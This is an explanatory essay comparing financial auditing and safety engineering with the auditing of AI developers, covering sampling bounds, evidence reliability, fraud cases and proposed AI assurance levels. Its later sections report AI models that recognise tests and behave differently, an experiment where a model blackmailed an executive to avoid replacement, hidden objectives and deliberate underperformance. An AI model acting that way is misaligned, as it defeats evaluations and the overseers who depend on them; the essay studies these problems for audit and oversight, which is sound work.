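The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more items or using better tests. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% for an account and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. Out of 100 such accounts, 80 would develop a material error and the company's controls would catch 40 of those errors. The auditor would have to find 35 of the other 40, leaving five undetected.

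The PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of the other risks and gives no formula. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the risk of material misstatement as the product of inherent risk and control risk. Multiplying them is useful for planning, but both inputs are judgments and may not be independent. For example, a company running out of money may press its managers to inflate the figures and also neglect the controls that would stop them.

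### Sampling $200 million of receivables

Auditors rarely check every customer's balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Under an older paragraph of the PCAOB's rules, the auditor chooses the sample size by considering the tolerable misstatement, the acceptable risk of wrongly approving the account, and the characteristics of the items.

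In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor samples individual dollars instead of customers. Suppose a company reports $200 million of receivables. The auditor can tolerate $5 million of overstatement, wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors.

1. The tolerable error is 2.5% of the total. If 2.5% of the dollars were false, each randomly chosen dollar would have a 97.5% chance of being a good one.
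2. The chance of choosing 120 good dollars in a row would be 0.975 multiplied by itself 120 times, which is just under 5%. The shortcut is to divide a factor of about 3 by 2.5%. The factor comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.
3. The auditor divides $200 million by 120 and gets an interval of about $1.67 million. From a random starting point within the first interval, the auditor picks one dollar in every $1.67 million and checks the whole balance it belongs to, for instance by writing to the customer.
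4. If every balance is correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the company has overstated its receivables by no more than $5 million.

Larger balances are more likely to enter the sample. The auditor will check any balance above $1.67 million, while a balance of $50,000 has a 3% chance of being checked. This method works well for finding overstatements but cannot test whether the records are complete, since the auditor can only pick dollars that the company recorded.

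A sample of 120 is large enough only if the auditor finds no errors. Suppose the auditor finds that a customer whose balance is recorded as $40,000 owes only $30,000. The overstatement is 25% of the recorded balance, so the auditor applies 25% to the $1.67 million interval and projects an error of about $417,000. The 95% upper limit rises from $5 million to about $5.7 million, which is more than the auditor can tolerate. The auditor then has to test more balances, ask the company to investigate and correct the account, or find other evidence.

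An auditor can use the audit risk model to justify a smaller sample. Testing at 95% confidence means a detection risk of 5%, which suits an auditor who assumes the worst about both inherent risk and controls. If the auditor can accept the 12.5% detection risk from the earlier example, the factor falls from 3 to about 2.1 and the sample from 120 to 84.

### The same factor in safety tests

The same calculation applies to a safety test, with failed trials in place of false dollars. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

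| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 250,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the tester allows for one. Such tests only put an upper bound on the failure rate, so a system that has passed 3,000 trials may never fail, but the trials cannot prove that.

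An auditor can accept an error limit of 2.5% for receivables. Safety limits are often thousands or millions of times lower, and the number of trials needed to test them rises in proportion.

### Software that must almost never fail

Critical computer systems in civil aircraft have long had a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

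In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy under test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

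Fixing bugs as they appear improves the software, but testing can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to project how long testers would need to find the last bug that had to be fixed. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a tester should believe after a test with no failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. To expect a billion failure-free hours with the same 50% probability, the tester would first have to see the software run for a billion hours without failing.

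### How safety engineers reply

Aircraft software has been much safer than tests could prove. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) supposed that each airliner had 100 critical systems and that tests could show only that each one failed less than once in 10,000 hours. On that evidence, the world's fleet could suffer about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually around 40 airliner accidents a year, from all causes. Regulators have to approve a system before it has such a record, so engineers look for other reasons to trust it.

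One reason for confidence is experience with similar products or with the method that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini found that this experience helps less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. A clean test on top of a good record adds some confidence, but not a dramatic amount. In another of their examples, an engineer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

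Redundancy does not avoid the need for an impossibly long test, because measuring how often very reliable versions of a program fail together would take just as long. Suppose three teams write separate versions and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli do this calculation but reject the assumption of independence, since different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

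*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way around part of this problem. Engineers pair a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no faults. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that both fail is at most the complex program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple program has a fault. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 and the probability of a fault is 1%, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. The assessor still has to justify the 1%, but the simple program is small enough that engineers may be able to prove whether it is correct.

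Bishop's argument relies on pilots, backup systems and repairs. In his worked example, the software has one dangerous fault. After each failure, engineers have a 10% chance of finding and fixing it, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If the airlines ground the fleet after each failure, they can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents before the fault is gone. If they keep flying and each repair takes three months, the average accident rate is no more than about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without repairs. Bishop concedes that early passengers could face a higher risk and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. The argument also depends on most failures being survivable, because engineers learn about the fault from failures that do not kill anyone.

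Engineers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, but doing so does not strengthen the weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the larger system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by requiring a plant's designers to assume that a program would fail at least once in every 10,000 times they needed it, however good it looked. Separate safety equipment had to provide any further reliability the plant needed.

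According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that their basic argument still held after 20 years. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that marked the results. Other writers had often credited the two with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

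### Why safety testers get less from the same arithmetic

The receivables are a finite list, so an auditor who distrusts a sample can, at some expense, check every balance. Nobody has a list of all the situations that a chemical plant or an AI model will encounter, so a tester cannot draw a random sample of them. The 3/*n* bound applies only to situations like the ones tested.

Test conditions may also differ from real use. A customer owes the same amount whether or not an auditor asks about it, but a relief valve that opens on a clean test bench may stick after a year of corrosive service. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no way to calculate its reliability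 at one site from its reliability at the other.

Attackers make rare failures a bigger problem because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million makes an AI model give dangerous help. Ordinary users may hardly ever type it, but someone who finds it can use it every day and share it. A dishonest manager can also try to evade a financial auditor by learning the auditor's thresholds and keeping each false entry small. But the false entries must be somewhere in the $200 million, and the larger they are, the more likely the auditor is to pick one.

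Finally, errors in accounts can cancel out. If a company overstates one customer's debt by $2 million and understates another's by the same amount, its total is correct. The SEC's staff limit how far auditors may rely on this, because a company that materially overstates its revenue misleads investors even if it overstates its expenses equally and reports the right profit. In safety, a plant cannot cancel a worker's death with an injury it prevented elsewhere. People do weigh harms against benefits when they choose between systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce the overall risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. The robot's failures would still matter even if patients might be right to choose it.

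### Materiality and the risk matrix

Safety engineers often rate a hazard on two scales, the severity of the harm and its likelihood, and put the ratings in a matrix. A simplified one for a chemical plant might look like this:

| Harm | About once a year | About once in 100 years | About once in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury needing first aid | Reduce if practical | Accept | Accept |
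| One death | Stop the process | Reduce | Accept |
| Fifty deaths | Stop the process | Stop the process | Reduce if practical |

Materiality has only one scale, because an accounting error has already happened. An auditor who finds that a company has overstated its receivables by $6 million only has to decide whether the error matters. An engineer using the risk matrix is judging an explosion that may never happen, so the engineer must also estimate its probability.

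Choosing the boundaries takes judgment in both methods. An accident that kills one person every 100 years and an accident that kills 50 people every 5,000 years both cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A company might still give the second a worse rating because a disaster of that size could destroy a town.

The right-hand column of the matrix is the hardest to support with evidence, since no one can watch a plant for a million years. Engineers therefore calculate the rate of a rare failure from the rates of more common events. If the pressure surges once in ten years, the alarm fails in one surge out of 100 and the relief valve fails in one out of 1,000, the vessel will burst about once in a million years. This calculation has the same form and weakness as the audit risk model. It assumes that the alarm and the valve fail independently, but one careless maintenance crew could disable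 both.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American lawmakers have set something close to a materiality level for AI. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois use a definition consistent with California's, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the new Illinois law by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

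The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An accountant's materiality threshold usually rises with the size of the company, but the $1 billion threshold is the same for every developer. The stricter duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and for a company just over that line, $1 billion is almost two years' revenue. A fixed threshold makes sense because the victims suffer no less when the developer is large.

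Treating the threshold as a materiality level also exposes gaps. The SEC's staff tell auditors to consider errors both separately and together, but the AI laws count each incident on its own, so 60 deaths in 60 unrelated incidents would not reach the threshold. Harm that builds up slowly across many users would be missed for the same reason.

Illinois's incident-reporting rules include something like the SEC's qualitative exceptions. As Latham & Watkins describes the rules, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, with no 50-person minimum. They must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

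The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. If a developer estimates that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a catastrophe in any year, the definition does not settle whether that risk is material. The developer could not confirm the estimate from experience either. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the yearly chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months.

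Auditors in Illinois will need a second threshold because, from 2028, they must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. Publishing a document two days late would probably not be material. A purely numerical rule would treat skipping one of the 200 tests on a developer's list as a deviation of 0.5%, but the omission would probably be material if the test checked whether a model can help with biological weapons.

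### What a few thousand prompts can show

Suppose a developer gives its model 3,000 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses them all. If the requests are independent samples from a defined set, and the developer has graded the answers correctly, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model would comply with less than about 0.1% of requests from that set. A rate just under that limit would still produce almost 10,000 dangerous answers across 10 million such requests.

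The evidence is often weaker than it looks from the number of prompts. If the developer wrote 300 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the model reacts the same way to every wording, the run is equivalent to only about 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1%. If the grader detects only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles.

A few thousand prompts are enough to measure average performance. A model that scores 90% on 3,000 independent questions has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. Smaller tests are less precise. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored four points apart on the virology test. If that test had 300 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, although comparing the models question by question could narrow it.

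Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, and one confirmed success may be enough. Showing that it lacks the ability is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has an ability, and often as evidence for narrow limits on what it can do. They reject such tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or that its catastrophic abilities stay within some bound, mainly because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it. Running more trials does not solve this problem, since three million clean results are no better than 3,000 if the model can recognise every test.

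Even when a model hides nothing, a short test can miss rare behaviour. If Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in 0.01% of completions, the upper limit Anthropic reported, a test of 3,000 prompts would include no such case about 74% of the time. A company that monitors its models in everyday use can observe far more trials than it could put in a benchmark, and can observe them under real conditions.

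Developers can also run far longer tests than aircraft engineers, since three million prompts are much cheaper than three billion hours of flight. The difficulty then lies in the test itself, as Littlewood and Strigini found with simulators. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, and somebody would have to check them before reporting that the run had no failures. The developer would also need millions of prompts that resemble what attackers would try.

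The result also applies only to the system as tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new run without failures before they can trust the repair. AI developers change their models and safeguards often, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the run of 3,000 prompts, the auditor could report the 0.1% bound with the model version, the source of the prompts and the grader's error rate, and state that the bound lapses when the developer retrains the model or changes its filters.

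## Evidence, access and deception by the audited company

The sampling calculation for receivables assumes that an auditor who checks a false balance will see that it is false. But a company that forges its customers' replies could pass all 120 checks. How much an audit establishes therefore depends on where the evidence came from and whether anyone had the motive and opportunity to tamper with it.

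### Seven ways of getting evidence

ISA 500 is the international standard on audit evidence. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, publishes the British version. That version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500 Audit Evidence* (2025), describes the same seven procedures as the PCAOB's AS 1105. Each procedure has a rough counterpart in safety and in AI.

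| Procedure | Financial audit | Safety audit | AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read a contract or look at a machine | Read a valve's test record and find the valve | Read training logs, release decisions and incident reports |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch operators follow the work-permit procedure | Watch staff run an evaluation or respond to an alert |
| Outside confirmation | Ask a bank to state the balance in writing | Ask the laboratory that calibrated the pressure gauge | Ask a cloud provider how much computing power the developer used |
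| Recalculation | Add up the invoices again | Redo the sums behind the size of a relief valve | Work out a refusal rate again from the individual answers |
| Reperformance | Repeat the company's bank reconciliation | Test some of the valves again | Rerun some of the developer's evaluations |
| Analytical procedures | Compare sales with deliveries | Compare repairs ordered with repairs paid for | Compare reported training runs with total chip use |
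| Inquiry | Question the sales manager | Interview the night shift | Ask safety staff how the company decided on a release |

Every audit procedure has its own weakness. Looking at a machine shows that it exists, but not who owns it or what it is worth. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is there, and people may work more carefully while an auditor is watching. Inquiry helps the auditor decide where to look, but under the PCAOB's rules, the company staff's answers alone can't show that a control works.

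Outside confirmation is the hardest of the seven to reproduce in AI. A bank keeps its own record of a company's balance and could lose money if that record is wrong. Hardly anyone outside an AI developer has an independent record of what happened during a training run. A cloud provider may know how much computing power the developer rented, but not necessarily what the developer did with it. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no rental record either.

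### How auditors rank evidence

Good evidence has to be relevant to the claim and reliable. ISA 500 offers five generalisations about reliability, and AS 1105 has close equivalents of four of them:

- Evidence from an independent outside source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company.
- Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce and store it.
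- What the auditor sees directly is more reliable than what the auditor hears about or infers.
- A document is more reliable than somebody's spoken account. (AS 1105 does not list this one.)
- An original is more reliable than a copy or a scan.

The FRC's text lists important exceptions, such as when an independent source does not know the answer. Auditors also gain more confidence when different kinds of evidence agree than from any one kind alone.

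Much of what looks like outside evidence now reaches the auditor through the company. If a finance clerk forwards a bank's statement as a PDF, the clerk could have changed it first. The PCAOB requires auditors to find out where the file came from and how the company received and stored it. They must then test whether anyone altered it, or test the controls that should prevent alterations. But the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and they have to investigate only when something suggests a document may not be genuine. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed stronger requirements for judging the reliability of evidence under ISA 500, with comments due by 15 December.

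By these rules, a score in a system card is internal evidence, and an auditor who runs the same test gets direct evidence. Even then, the developer controls which model answers the auditor's questions. Unless the auditor checks that customers get the same model, even good evidence may apply only to a system that nobody uses.

### Error and fraud

If a clerk mistakenly records a $30,000 sale as $40,000, the customer's invoice will reveal the error. But a manager who inflates the sale on purpose can also forge the invoice. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The auditor looks for fraud that makes the accounts materially wrong, and leaves it to others to decide whether anyone broke the law.

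According to the standard, auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees. Managers can alter the records themselves or override the controls that would catch a junior colleague. Procedures that are good at detecting error may fail to detect fraud. In the earlier audit risk model example, the auditor could accept a 12.5% chance of missing a material error and chose the sample size accordingly. If somebody has forged the evidence for every false balance, the chance of missing the fraud could be close to 100%, even with a larger sample.

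Auditors must aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material fraud. They look for pressure on managers, opportunities to cheat and attitudes that might excuse cheating. They must investigate when people give inconsistent answers. They also compare management's past estimates with what happened, since a bank that has underestimated its bad loans five years running may be doing it deliberately. Someone auditing an AI developer could likewise compare the developer's past forecasts of its models' abilities with the later results.

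The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), auditors must now design their procedures without a bias towards confirming or contradicting what managers claim. The IAASB also removed wording that could have weakened auditors' scepticism.

### Wirecard's missing bank balances

Wirecard, a German payments company, earned most of its reported profit through three partner firms, which processed card payments for customers Wirecard had referred to them. Much of the money they owed Wirecard supposedly went into escrow accounts that a trustee managed. After the *Financial Times* questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. The company's regular auditor was EY.

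KPMG (2020) examined the years 2016 to 2018, when the partners had supposedly paid about €1 billion into the escrow accounts. The only evidence for these payments was the trustee's own confirmation of the balances. KPMG received no bank statements for them, and the trustee had ended its contract and stopped answering Wirecard's inquiries. KPMG also received no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed whether the trustee was reliable. KPMG could match another €85 million to bank statements, but these came from Wirecard Bank, which belonged to the group.

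A trustee's letter ranks fairly high as evidence because it comes from outside the company. But Wirecard's companies had hired the trustee. A confirmation directly from the bank that was supposed to be holding the money would have been much stronger evidence.

There were other warning signs. Nearly all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate, and some arrived months late. Wirecard told KPMG that nobody had taken formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY later produced such minutes. By the end of the investigation, Wirecard's managers had not supplied the final letter vouching for the information they had provided. Under ISA 500, a refusal to give such a letter counts as audit evidence.

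KPMG had over 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had raised no significant doubts about their authenticity. Even with this additional data, it reported in April 2020 that it could not say whether the revenues of 2016 to 2018 existed. This result was useful because KPMG had declined to accept evidence that stopped at the trustee. As a forensic investigator, it had set out to trace transactions back to their origin, which a yearly audit does not always do.

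On 22 June 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that forged papers about a €50 million payment went to KPMG and EY. The accountant denied involvement in the wider fraud. A Munich court plans to give its verdict in the criminal trial on 14 January 2027, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026).

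### The Ali Enterprises factory

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified that the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, an international standard on working conditions that includes health and safety. A local subcontractor had done the inspection. On 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but usable exits would still have saved lives.

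An unlocked exit is weak evidence if managers know when the auditor is coming, because they can unlock it for the visit and lock it again afterwards. An auditor learns more by arriving unannounced on a night shift, or by talking to workers away from the factory, where managers can't listen. RINA also depended on another firm's account of the building, which is indirect evidence in the accountants' ranking.

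Deception does not explain everything, though. Managers can unlock a door for an afternoon, but they can hardly hide the bars on a row of windows. An inspector who missed the bars, or saw them and accepted them, would have needed only to look at the windows and apply the standard, not to gather more sophisticated evidence.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised this test from signals such as steering, speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

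Repeating the laboratory emissions test would have given regulators the same clean result. Engineers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014, they reported that two of the three diesel cars they tested far exceeded the emissions limit. This showed that laboratory and road results differed, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015.

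The university's method would work for many safety claims. An auditor who suspects that a system performs well only in the official test can measure it outside that test, under conditions the system cannot distinguish from normal use.

### Models that recognise a test

A dishonest bookkeeper can falsify a ledger before an audit, but the ledger does not change when the auditor opens it. An AI model may produce different outputs when its prompt looks like a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect laboratory emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for instance because its training data describes similar tests.

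*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Developers have since replaced those early-2025 models with much more capable ones.

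Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement. The model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it treated it as a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. But an auditor who saw only the second group would have badly underestimated how often the model chose blackmail.

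Test results are weaker evidence even if the model recognises only some of the requests as tests. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, but recognises 90% of them as test questions and would refuse those however it behaves in normal use. Only the other 300 requests provide evidence about normal use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The auditor could not make this correction without measuring how many requests the model had recognised.

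A model that behaves differently in tests fits badly into the accountants' two categories, error and fraud. Under the fraud standard, deception must come from people, such as managers, employees or third parties. If nobody at the developer intended the model to behave this way, the company has made an honest error. Yet the auditor needs the methods that accountants use against fraud, because the evidence is systematically misleading and collecting more of it does not help.

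### Levels of access

Researchers classify an auditor's access to an AI system by how much the auditor can see and change:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send prompts and read the answers, as a customer can.
- Gray-box access reveals some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity. The auditor can also retrain the model to see what it is capable of.
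- Outside-the-box access means documents, data, records and people around the model, such as training logs and staff.

Writers draw the boundaries differently. Brundage and colleagues, for example, describe the access they expect for the lowest level of audit as black-box, except that it includes word probabilities.

An accountant with only black-box access to a shop would have to judge its accounts by buying things there. Some facts about an AI system are equally hard to learn from outside. For example, to find out how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, an auditor needs a version without them, which developers do not normally offer to customers.

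Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since a thief could copy a model's weights and outside auditors make a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues suggest using methods from company mergers, where selected people examine confidential records in isolated rooms or on isolated computer systems. An auditor could also work at the developer's office on a monitored computer. Secure hardware could let both sides keep their secrets during a test. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

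The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official driving pattern, and a developer that sees an auditor's questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests.

Deep access to one model won't reveal another that the developer has not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which can run for a total of 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month. If the developer's records explain 6.5 million of those hours, the auditor can ask about the other 700,000. The chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have trained something it did not disclose. This would let AI auditors test whether the developer's disclosures are complete, much as accountants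 compare stock with deliveries. Compute accounting is technically difficult, however, and in less demanding audits the auditors would probably have to trust the developer's figures.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. They base this on the accounting standards for modified opinions, under which an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must not sign a clean report.

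### The case against relying on behavioural tests

In a May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu reject behavioural tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They also examine AI laws and guidelines from around the world, comparing the access that each one's accepted evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They call the shortfall the audit gap. Of the seven examples they discuss most closely, California's SB 53 gets the worst rating, because claims about catastrophic risk seem to require evidence from inside the model. Singapore's AI Verify gets the best, because it breaks broad principles into specific tests, many of which evaluators can run from outside.

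The comparison depends on how one reads the laws. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing and following its own framework, without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that complying with a law differs from verifying the underlying claim, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgment. The objection weakens the suggestion that governments already demand impossible proof, but the claims are still just as hard to verify.

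Another reply is that auditors rarely prove that something is absent. Accountants give reasonable assurance about fraud while admitting that they may miss it, and behavioural tests could do the same for models that hide their objectives imperfectly. If a model reveals a hidden objective once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 independent runs will catch it about 95% of the time. A model that never revealed its objective would still pass, so the disagreement is partly about how well a model could conceal one.

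Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which several teams searched a model for an objective that other researchers had planted. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than the team without access to the data. Another experiment used linear probes, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

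These results are impressive, but a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but flag about 10,000 honest answers too, so roughly one alarm in 100 would be real. The probe could still help investigators decide where to look. Both experiments also required access that outside evaluators do not routinely have. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

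A developer can also limit the damage a model could do without establishing what its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which giving models a way to escalate a problem substantially reduced blackmail, but they object that the underlying tendency remained. Safety engineers often accept a remaining hazard and limit its effects. They fit a relief valve, for example, because they cannot guarantee that the pressure will never rise. This approach is reasonable if the controls do not depend on the model's cooperation, and an auditor can test them more easily than a claim about hidden objectives.

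### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit supports. At each higher level, auditors need more access and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor still assumes | Conclusion it could support | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
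| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months or more; gray-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Possible by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
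| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has found an entirely new method of evasion | The company keeps to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can reveal an obvious dangerous ability or a glaring gap in the company's documents. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, reruns a sample of the company's tests and looks for models that deliberately underperform. The auditor also checks that customers receive the model that was tested. These checks should expose companies that are careless or publish only their favourable results.

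AAL-2 would probably not have exposed a fraud like Wirecard's, because auditors at that level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Financial auditors aim for reasonable assurance against material fraud as well as error. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues set as the near-term goal for the leading developers, is therefore a lower standard in this respect than investors already expect from an ordinary financial audit.

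Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could. AAL-4 is meant for that case and borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may try to deceive it. Several teams would work independently, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think such audits may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

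Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Access has improved since January. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with standing access inside the companies. These arrangements make longer and deeper audits more practical, but they do not by themselves amount to AAL-3, which also gives auditors the authority to examine any system, process or decision.

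### When an audit conclusion expires

A financial auditor who signs an opinion in March is usually judging a year that ended in December. The company keeps trading, but its later sales don't count toward that year. An AI developer, by contrast, may change its system every week, so it could make a dozen changes during a three-month audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors could review management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change daily, such as a model's behaviour and settings, and raise an alarm if they moved outside agreed limits.

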